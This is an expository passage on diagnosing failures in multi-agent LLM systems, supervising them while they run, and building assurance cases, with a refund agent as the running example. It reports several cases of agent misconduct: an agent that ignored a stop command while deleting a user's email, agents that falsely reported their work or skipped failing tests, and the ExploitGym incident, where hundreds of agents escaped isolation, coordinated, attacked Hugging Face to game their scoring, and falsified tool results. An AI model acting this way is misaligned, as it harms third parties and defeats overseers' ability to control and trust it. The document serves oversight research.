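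The text game runs contained another clue to where the error was. The researchers injected each error by adding an instruction to the model's prompt, and the agent stopped writing down its reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with written reasoning therefore located the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, without moving the error itself, the smaller model's score fell by about 98 points and the larger one's by 31 to 36. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

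Xu and Gao did not test *ReCast*, so its 91.4% may reflect real skill or may come partly from clues like these. Its lower scores on Who&When better indicate how it would do on failures that nobody planted.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected and natural failures. The word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two methods tied overall only because of the proportion of injected to natural failures in the test. Part of the difference between the injected and natural results may come from the tasks, since every coding failure in the test was injected.

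### A rule that never reads the trace

Natural failures can also contain regularities that inflate a score. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined simulated customer-service runs for an airline and a shop. On three of their five sets of failures, a rule that always named the last step matched the label in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, beating every other method they tested, including GPT-4o reading the run. On the other two sets, the rule matched the label in only 15% and 41% of cases.

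The rule did well because in most of these failures the agent gave up, for instance by passing the customer to a person. The labels marked giving up as the decisive step, and it usually happens at the end of the run.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how far a method improves on rules that ignore the content. For each benchmark, they measure the accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step. They choose the best rule on a random half of the runs and measure it on the other half, repeating this many times so that the choice doesn't flatter the rule. If Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f and A is the accuracy of the best rule, the corrected score is

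L = Acc(f) − A

They then test whether L could be due to chance, allowing for the number of methods compared. On Who&When, the best rule for the automatic teams is to name the first step, which is right 15.9% of the time. For the hand-built systems, the best rule is to name the last step, which is right 12.1% of the time. The next table shows published results with the correction applied.

| Method | Automatic teams: accuracy and gain | Clear advantage? | Hand-built systems: accuracy and gain | Clear advantage? |
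|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, +35.7 | Yes | 27.6%, +15.5 | Yes |
| CHIEF | Not included | – | 29.3%, +17.2 | Yes |
| *AgenTracer*, without the right answer | 37.3%, +21.4 | Yes | Not included | – |
| *AgenTracer*, best result | 42.9%, +27.0 | Yes | 20.7%, +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, +22.2 | Yes | 17.2%, +5.1 | No |
| Best original result, 2025 | 25.4%, +9.5 | No | 8.6%, −3.4 | No |

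The audit did not include the adaptive graphs. They gain about 39 and 17 points over the same baselines. On the hand-built systems they found 17 of 58 steps, as many as CHIEF, so they would also pass the same test. *ReCast* would gain about 30 and 21 points over the baselines.

The correction depends on which simple rules it includes. Always naming the second step is right for 26.0% of the automatic teams' failures, slightly better than the best original method. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT still score well above that, so these recent methods do use information in the trace. A raw accuracy of 25% on this benchmark would not be evidence that a method does so.

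### Failures with no decisive step

In many failed runs, no single action made failure inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif looked for such an action by replaying each failed run. At each point, they applied the correct changes to a copy of the database and checked whether it could still reach the required final state. If one of the agent's actions made this impossible, that action was the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one.

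Suppose the refund agent looks up the late order, apologises and passes the complaint to a person without paying. The shop can still pay the 18 euros, so no step has made the right outcome impossible. The agent failed by leaving out the payment, and tracing the failure to the last step only identifies where it stopped. By contrast, the shop may be unable to recover the 45-euro payment.

The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step varied widely.

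| Agent and task | Share with a confirmed decisive step |
|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, airline | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop | 2.3% |
| CoderForge 32B, software bugs | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 36.4% |
| GPT-4.1, shop in a newer benchmark | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1, telecom in the newer benchmark | 87.4% |

The 11.1% figure comes from one small model on two kinds of task, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. It also depends on how recoverability is defined. For the software bugs, the researchers counted a run as recoverable if applying the reference repair made the tests pass. When they asked only whether the repair could still be applied, the share of unrecoverable runs rose from 7.6% to 52.4%.

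The simple rules lost their advantage on the 38 failures with a confirmed step, where the best rule was right 44.2% of the time and a random guess 42.5%. Both figures are high because the runs were short, and the sample is too small to rank attribution methods.

Some apparent model errors also came from the labelling convention. When the researchers told Mistral 24B that the labels place an omission at the point where the agent gives up, its agreement with them rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The model had been tracing omissions to an earlier cause, which may be what a developer wants. For an omission, it is probably more useful to ask which component was responsible for acting.

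### What a trace must record

Missing records limit every method. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because the traces contained only what each component wrote, not what it received. They measured the effect of missing information by removing it from their own traces.

| Information available | Component named | Step named |
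|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's configuration and design | 57% | 23% |
| Without each component's input | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Inputs matter most for finding the step that failed. Without them, a developer looking at the refund could see that the planner left a subtraction out of its instructions, but not whether it had received the earlier refund. The configuration, which includes each component's instructions and tools, would show whether the critic had to check the policy or only the arithmetic.

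A useful trace of the refund would contain:

- the complaint, the order record and everything else each component received
- each component's instructions, tools and model version
- every tool call, with its arguments, result and status, including which version of the policy page the executor read
- links showing which earlier outputs each step used
- the final payment and the amount the shop actually owed

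The last item requires someone to work out the right answer, and having that answer also makes attribution easier. Chen and colleagues found 30.3% of the steps when they used the right answer and 26.1% when they did not.

To replay a run from a given step, the developer needs a log and a way to restore the database and memory as they were before that step. The developer must also be able to run the tools on a copy where payments and e-mails have no real effect. One successful rerun with a correction may be luck, so the developer should also repeat the original step without it.

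The method used to record an agent's steps can affect how the agent performs. *CausalFlow* requires its agent to write each step in a fixed format and state that step's dependencies. That agent solved 75.0% of school mathematics problems before any repairs, compared with 88.1% for the same model writing freely. Chen and colleagues instead left the agents unchanged and placed a small program between them and the models to copy every request and response. That seems safer for a working system, although a developer would still have to reconstruct the links between steps afterwards.

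## Supervising a workflow while it runs

A trace can show why the shop refunded 45 euros, but by the time anyone reads it, the customer has the money. A supervisor watching the run can stop the payment if they look at the right moment and recognise the mistake. The supervisor may be a person or a program, including another model, and works alongside the agent's own rule checks and critics.

### Where a supervisor can step in

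| Point | What the supervisor sees | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The request and the intended steps, but no tool results | The whole plan, before it has any effect |
| Checkpoint before an irreversible action | The run so far and the exact action proposed | That action and whatever depends on it |
| Limit on time or spending | Running totals, such as minutes, steps or euros | Further cost after the total reaches the limit |
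| Stop command | Whatever the screen or an alert shows at that moment | Actions that have not started yet |
| Review afterwards | The full trace and the result | Repeats in later runs, and harm that someone can still undo |

Someone reviewing the refund agent's plan could have noticed the missing subtraction, but only with the order record open. At the checkpoint before the payment, the reviewer would have had a specific amount, 45 euros, to compare with the 18 euros the shop owed. A limit of 50 euros per payment would not have stopped the refund. Limits work better against an agent that keeps running without making progress, because a program can enforce them without understanding the task.

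A stop command has to be enforced outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an agent that began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting, and continued after she told it to stop. Software that refuses further tool calls or withdraws the agent's credentials works even if the model ignores the command. Stopping a run this way may still leave a task half done, so whoever stops it also needs a list of the actions already completed.

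In practice people combine these points. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Some set limits in advance, some followed the work as it happened and some reviewed it afterwards. How closely they looked depended on trust, time pressure and what could go wrong. The researchers also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. They recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If users can reject only the action, an agent that is refused a 45-euro refund might propose a 44-euro one instead.

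How much a supervisor can tell from a partial run depends on the task. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested automated methods for predicting whether a run would fail, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On 376 programming runs, the best method using partial traces scored 0.818, averaged over four points in the run, and the best method using the finished trace scored 0.850. On 660 customer-service runs, the corresponding scores were 0.645 and 0.665. Waiting for the end therefore seems to have helped little, and in customer service many failures were hard to tell from successes even with the complete trace.

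### Failures that users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a failure when an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, but not when the agent just wasn't capable enough. They gave the general-purpose model GPT-5.1 definitions and examples, and it found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

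Judged by people's labels on a sample of posts, about 95% of the failures the model flagged were real, but it missed about a third of all the real failures.

| Kind of failure | Share of reports | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress |
| Departing from instructions or plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction |
| False accounts of the work | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took |
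| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task |
| Poor social behaviour | 6.8% | Unwarranted confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Passing data to people with no right to it |
| Meeting a measure but not its purpose | 1.9% | Skipping a failing test so that the tests pass |

Continuing to run without making progress was the largest category, at 15.4%. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A limit on time or spending would end such a run. False accounts by the agent are harder to deal with, because a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary will miss them.

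Each failure's share of the Reddit reports reflects what people post about, which is mostly programming, not how often the failure occurs. To learn more about frequency, the researchers showed each of 73 experienced users short scenarios of five kinds of failure. How often these users had met a failure was unrelated to its share of the reports. When asked at the start to recall a failure of their own, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one.

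Participants tended to expect the failures they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. They gave agents bypassing security controls the highest severity rating, at 4.24 out of 5. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't, though this may be partly because nobody can report a failure they missed. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information had experienced it, which could mean it is rare or usually goes unnoticed.

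Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users a preview of the work before a run and organising progress by goal rather than as a list of events. Afterwards, users should get evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots, instead of the agent's report. One participant already worked this way, reading the actual code changes before accepting them.

### The load of approving everything

The most cautious policy is to have a person approve every irreversible action. In the simulated online shop built by Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a run had 17 such checkpoints on average, and between 6 and 38 in individual runs. A company with 1,000 similar runs a day, whose reviewers spend 30 seconds on each checkpoint, would need

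1,000 × 17 × 30 seconds = 510,000 seconds ≈ 142 hours of review a day

At 30 seconds per checkpoint, the company would need about 18 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day. Thirty seconds is also a short time to open an order record, find the current policy and work out a refund. At two minutes per checkpoint, the company would need 567 hours of review a day, or about 71 people.

If software approved 95% of the 17,000 requests and sent the other 850 to reviewers, review would take about seven hours. The reviewers would have time to check each one properly, but they would never see mistakes among the 16,150 requests that the software approved. The company would have to check a sample of those to estimate how many were mistakes.

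### What people do with approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requested actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users may take plans more seriously, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

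Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

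An automated check, called auto mode, blocked the same command in 937 cases (89%). Testers had approved the command in 800 of these cases, and they refused it in only six cases where the check allowed it. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone.

At the testers' rate, human reviewers would catch few dangerous requests at the company with 1,000 runs. If ten of its 17,000 daily requests were dangerous, reviewers would work 142 hours a day and stop one or two of them. Actual reviewers could do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and would not have been harmed by a mistake.

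Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

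As users gain experience, they may move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

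Poor approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned approval off or allowed everything in advance. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

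People could instead set standing rules to avoid making the same decision repeatedly. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, one relied on an automated review, and one chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

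The share of excessive actions blocked by the group with standing rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the run. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once setup was included.

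The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the rules did worse. It does show that writing a rule can leave the decision for later. A shop that sets refunds to "ask", for example, must still decide which refunds are acceptable. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from tired reviewers would ask less often just when they had stopped paying attention.

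### Diagnosing a failure and preventing one

A model doesn't tire after 50 requests, so it could take over some of this work. Canale and Soulis tested how well models do it, and whether models that are good at explaining failures are also good at preventing them. Many tasks in their simulated shop resemble the refund example. The acting model, or worker, has to find the current policy among outdated ones, calculate compensation for late deliveries and deduct earlier refunds. A program then compares the shop's final records with the correct result, to the cent.

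The researchers wanted to exclude failures that happened by chance. After each failure, they had the worker retry the task twice and kept the task only if at least two of the three attempts failed. They then restarted each failed run from its first checkpoint five times, without changing anything, and kept it if at most one of the five succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps.

In the diagnosis test, a model read a whole failed run, knowing that it had failed, and named one step and one replacement action. The researchers tested each answer by counterfactual replay, with the same worker continuing five times from the replacement. As a placebo, they also replayed the worker's original action five times. The score is

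causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

In one run, the refunds were right but the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the e-mail. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five under the placebo, so each model scored 100 − 20 = 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund instead, and all five continuations failed. Three of five had succeeded with the original action, so it scored 0 − 60 = −60 points.

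The placebo matters because some runs recover without help. Restarting from a random step with nothing changed led to success 27.7% of the time, and under a simpler score those successes would have been attributed to the diagnosis.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The order also depends on settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4 with a larger reasoning budget, which would have put it fourth. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

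For live supervision, the researchers added 25 runs that normally succeed, making 87 in total. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model received the run so far, but not its eventual outcome, and either let the action proceed or replaced it. It could replace only one action per run. Each replacement carried a five-point penalty, whether or not it helped.

| Supervisor | Diagnosis score | Live effect on failing runs | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net live score |
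|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not tested | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

The net score is averaged over all 87 runs, with 5 subtracted for each interruption. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted all 62 failing runs and three good ones, and had no effect on the good ones, so its score is (62 × 30.6 − 65 × 5)/87 = 18.1.

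GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but was the weakest live supervisor. On the same 62 failures, its live interventions scored 14.5 points lower than its diagnoses. It tended to step in early, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the worker read something, such as a policy or an order. The worker could still make the same mistake later. The other supervisors more often corrected the pending action. Of the four models tested on both tasks, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a significant gap, so the study doesn't establish that a model's skill at diagnosis usually differs from its skill at prevention. The gap is still a good reason to test a supervisor on live runs before relying on it.

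All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run, but they differed mostly in how often their interventions worked. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best, even though it had also been the worker in 41 of the 62 failures. A model can apparently correct mistakes made by another instance of itself when it has one action to examine, and a model this small could be cheap enough to run at every checkpoint.

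False alarms would matter much more in an ordinary business, where most runs succeed. Suppose ten of 1,000 daily runs are heading for failure. At the rates in the table, Claude Haiku 5.5 would save about 3.6 of them and interrupt about 40 good runs. GPT-6 Luna would save about 3.3 and interrupt about 317. If 20 interruptions do as much harm as one failed run, as the five-point charge implies, Claude Haiku 5.5 would be worth using and GPT-6 Luna would do more harm than good. The test included only 25 good runs, so these rates are very uncertain.

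The shop was simulated and all the workers were small models. The researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger worker, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but in 210 attempts they found no failures stable enough to use. Nobody yet knows whether supervisors would do as well against the rarer mistakes of better agents.

### Many agents acting together

A supervisor who follows one run at a time can miss what a group of agents is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that many of them found a way to communicate and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates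 AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The logs show that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to cheat the scoring. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task.

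The agents also divided up the work. One issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR believes the group reached some results that even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone.

OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal service. It began a security investigation, paused some tests and replaced the service, which erased the messages on it. It let the tests restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again. Most of the agents involved stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Monitoring totals across all runs, such as the traffic on a shared service, can therefore reveal a problem that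 isn't obvious in any single run, but stopping the agents helps only briefly if the next ones can do the same thing.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR cannot rule out subtler ones. The investigators note that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. A supervisor should still keep a copy of the records where agents cannot change them.

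Even if the records had been complete, people could not have read them all, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes that took time to discover, and they sometimes described the attackers' conduct too charitably. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the agreed scope did not include how well its safeguards worked.

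METR learned much of what it did about the agents' motives from their written reasoning. Future investigators may have less of it to read. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

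## Arguing that the whole system is safe enough

Rule checks, critics, reviewers and monitors each stop some failures. Before a shop lets its refund agent send money, someone has to decide whether together they stop enough, and an assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy of claims. Evidence such as a test result or an inspection supports the lowest claims, and an argument explains why those claims establish the one at the top.

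The top claim needs a number and a scope, because nobody can test "the refund agent is safe". The shop might claim that this agent overpays in fewer than 1 in 10,000 late-delivery complaints handled under the current policy. This claim doesn't cover damaged goods, next year's policy or refunds that are too small.

### Missing, wrong, late or repeated

An analyst looks for hazards before choosing safeguards. In HAZOP, a long-established engineering method, the analyst takes each output and asks what might happen if it were absent, wrong or late. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI, such as whether the output is a lie, biased or offensive. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) concentrates on the commands that pass between parts of a system, because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025)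 lists four ways a command can be unsafe: the system omits it, gives it when doing so causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

The next table asks similar questions about each message in the refund agent.

| Message | Missing | Wrong | Late | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order record, to the planner | It lacks the earlier refund | It belongs to another order | It predates a refund that an employee has just made | One complaint starts two runs |
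| Instructions, to the executor | They omit the subtraction | They name the wrong order | They arrive after an employee has settled the complaint | The executor prepares two payments |
| Proposed payment, to the critic | It lacks the source of the rate | It uses 15% instead of 10% | The policy has changed since the calculation | The critic reviews a proposal it has already approved |
| Verdict, to the payment tool | The software treats silence as approval | The critic approves 45 euros | Another refund has gone out since the check | One approval releases two payments |
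| Payment request, to the bank | The customer gets nothing | The money goes to another account | The payment goes through after the agent has given up on it | The customer gets the money twice |

Some of these hazards can occur even when every component works correctly. The critic might correctly approve an 18-euro refund at 10:00, an employee might issue the same refund by phone at 10:01, and the tool might pay it again at 10:02. One hazard can also lead to another, as when the bank's reply is lost and the agent repeats the payment.

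*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses such an analysis to derive rules that software can enforce. Its example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send e-mail. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting with the user's consent, but its e-mail to colleagues reveals the appointment, even though nobody attacked the agent and all three tools worked.

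The researchers list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, turn each value into a possible loss, and work out which behaviour could cause it. The user values privacy, so an e-mail must leave out anything its recipient has no right to see. Colleagues want to hear about changes promptly, so every change to an event must lead directly to one e-mail to each attendee. They then build a logical model of the system and use a program to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program finds leaks when the model lacks the rules but none once they are added, and ordinary rescheduling still works. This result applies to a model, not a working agent, and depends on private information being labelled correctly.

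The checking software needs the same analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety analysis tool that includes a language model, validators, a voting stage, an export check and an engineer. The hazards include a report released with unresolved errors and a model call missing from the log. Traces with gaps like that would be poor evidence in the shop's assurance case.

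### A case for the refund agent

Every overpayment has to pass through the payment tool, so the strongest safeguard belongs there. Bloomfield and Rushby use "guard" for a component that checks a system's behaviour while it runs. The shop's guard would be a short program that uses only the shop's own records to apply the 10% limit on an order's total refunds and to block any payment that doesn't go to the original payment method.

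The top claim then rests on five narrower ones.

| Claim | Safeguard | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the guard | Only the guarded software holds the bank credentials | An inspection of access rights | Someone may later add another route |
| The guard applies the policy correctly | A short program with a fixed rule | Code review, and tests in which 18 euros passes and 18.01 fails | The policy may have exceptions that the program lacks |
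| The records show every earlier refund | The payment software writes each refund to the order | A monthly comparison with bank statements | Employees may give vouchers that appear in neither |
| The order was late | The guard compares the promised and actual delivery dates | A check of sampled orders with the courier | The courier's dates may be wrong |
| One debt leads to one payment | An idempotency key, and a check and payment in one indivisible step | Tests that cut the connection or run two agents at once | The bank may recognise a key for only a limited time |

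Setting out the claims shows that the guard also has to check the delivery date, because the 10% limit alone would let the agent pay customers whose orders arrived on time.

This argument relies on none of the three models, but it covers only overpayment. The guard would block the 45 euros but would not calculate the 18 euros the customer should get, and it would allow a payment of 5 euros. The shop might also want to claim that 99% of customers receive the right amount within a week. That claim depends on the planner, executor and critic, and the shop can support it only with evidence about complete runs.

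### Contracts between components

A contract states the assumptions behind such evidence. The refund agent's executor might guarantee the right amount provided that its instructions mention every earlier refund and the policy page is current. The planner's contract then has to guarantee complete instructions, and whoever maintains the website has to guarantee that the page is current. Both assumptions were false in the failed refund, so the executor paid the wrong amount without breaking its contract. A developer checking the written assumptions would know to look at the planner and the old page.

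Some contracts allow behaviour to vary. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints, where one violation breaks the contract, from soft ones, where the agent may recover within a set number of steps. For the shop, overpayment would be a hard violation and a curt message would be a soft one.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that the software around a model should enforce a safety contract and produce checkable evidence for every run. They support this with a survey of 52 incidents and a count of machine-learning conference papers, which found 8 to 12 times as many papers on safety during training as on safety in use. The count shows where researchers have focused, but not whether contracts would have prevented the incidents.

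*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) turns contracts about a single agent's tool calls into simple state machines that check each call as it happens. A composed agent also needs contracts combined across several agents, which the paper leaves to future work.

### A care robot with three layers of checks

Bensalem and colleagues propose three stages of checking, which form layers linked by contracts. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan.

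| Layer | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| User | An authorised person made the request | The plan visits only permitted rooms, includes the water deliveries and follows policy and ethical rules |
| Operational | The user layer's guarantee | The robot acts only in approved conditions and within a speed limit |
| Functional | The operational layer's guarantee | The robot avoids collisions, limits its force and stops safely after a violation |

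The user layer would reject a plan that left out the water or took the robot's cameras through a bathroom. The operational layer uses current sensor data to block the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and to set a speed limit for the dark corridor to Room 12. The functional layer works while the robot moves, for example by stopping it when a resident steps into the corridor. If furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this upwards and the system makes a new plan.

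### Combining the probabilities

Each layer keeps its guarantee only with some probability. By the chain rule, the probability that all three hold is

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

where U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, which give 0.857. The formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because each factor already takes account of the earlier layers. For example, the operational layer succeeds 90% of the time overall but 94% of the time when the user layer has already removed bad plans.

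Few developers have measured these conditional probabilities. If they know only how often each part works on its own, they can still calculate a minimum. Suppose k parts work with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The chance that at least one fails is largest when no two ever fail in the same run, and it then equals the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Therefore

P(all work) ≥ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) − (k − 1)

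The system also can't be more reliable than its weakest part, which gives a maximum.

| System | Minimum | If independent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's layers, at 95%, 90% and 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% |
| Ten parts at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Twenty parts at 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |

Twenty parts could each fail in a different 5% of runs, so that every run contains a failure. The guaranteed minimum share of failure-free runs is therefore zero, which is correct but useless for a decision. Good results from separate component tests are compatible with almost any result for the whole system.

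The paper also calculates an exact value of 0.826 by assuming that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs. But its conditional probabilities imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 1 − 0.95 − 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.94 = 4.3% of runs, so 0.826 and 0.857 rest on inconsistent assumptions. Its stated lower bound of 0.830 is above the exact value from the same assumptions. The formula behind that bound, which adds the probabilities of joint failure to the minimum, actually gives an upper bound. A company that used 0.830 as a minimum would overstate the system's safety.

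Shared failures can help or harm the system, depending on what its components do for each other. For example, two components might each fail 10% of the time.

| | Independent failures | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 81% | 90% |
| Both fail | 1% | 10% |

When a system needs two models to both work, it is more reliable if their failures coincide than if they fail independently. But when one model is there to catch the other's mistakes, coinciding failures make a mistake ten times more likely to get through.

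Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap in an experiment with 18,000 runs, in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between their failures. Whether that model came from the same company or another made no significant difference.

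They also propose raising the guaranteed minimum, without assuming independence, by measuring how often components succeed together. For a four-stage system, using fourteen such measurements instead of ten raised the minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. This is still low, but it rests on data about the combined system. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be worse than having no model, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the estimate around the wrong value and nothing warns the developer.

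### Are three layers really required?

Bensalem and colleagues claim that at least three layers are necessary because the information they need arrives at different times. Two runs can have the same plan even though Room 15 is free in one and closed in the other, so checking the plan alone can't distinguish them. Two runs can also start in the same conditions and differ only in whether someone steps in front of the robot. The robot needs permission before it acts, because nobody can undo a physical action. According to the paper, any two-stage design either leaves something unchecked or actually contains three stages.

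This is a good argument for checking the robot at three different times, but a weaker one for three separate layers, because it counts any single component that checks at three times as three layers. That makes the claim true almost by definition. The researchers want visible boundaries so that people can audit each layer and estimate its probability. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't prove that other designs are unsafe.

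The shop's guard is a case for merging two of the layers. It reads the current records and pays in one indivisible step, so no other agent can pay in between. The merged version is safer here, and the program is short enough for a person to inspect as a whole, although Bensalem and colleagues could reply that the guard still checks before it pays. Some rules also involve more than one layer. For example, whether a visit disturbs someone's rest depends both on the caregiver's instruction and on whether the resident is asleep.

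The paper discusses four other views. One is that developers could train safety into the model. The researchers think training complements separate checks but doubt it can replace them, because certification requires guarantees that people can examine. Another is that safety guarantees should be absolute. The researchers agree where this is achievable, as with the shop's payment limit, but not for a whole system with a variable model and noisy sensors.

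Running three checks in sequence may also be too slow, so the researchers limit the proposal to agents whose plans cover much longer periods than the checks take. Finally, a layer can be safe by blocking everything, and the researchers acknowledge that their guarantees don't measure usefulness. Safety and usefulness are hard to separate in a care home, because a robot that stays on its charger avoids every collision but leaves residents without water.

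The proposal's main limitation for composed agents is that it covers only a single agent. The user layer compares the plan with a person's request but does not check messages between agents, which is where the refund went wrong. The researchers suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to the person who authorised it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Tests of the complete system avoid the problem of combining probabilities. Suppose the true failure rate is p and runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

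(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

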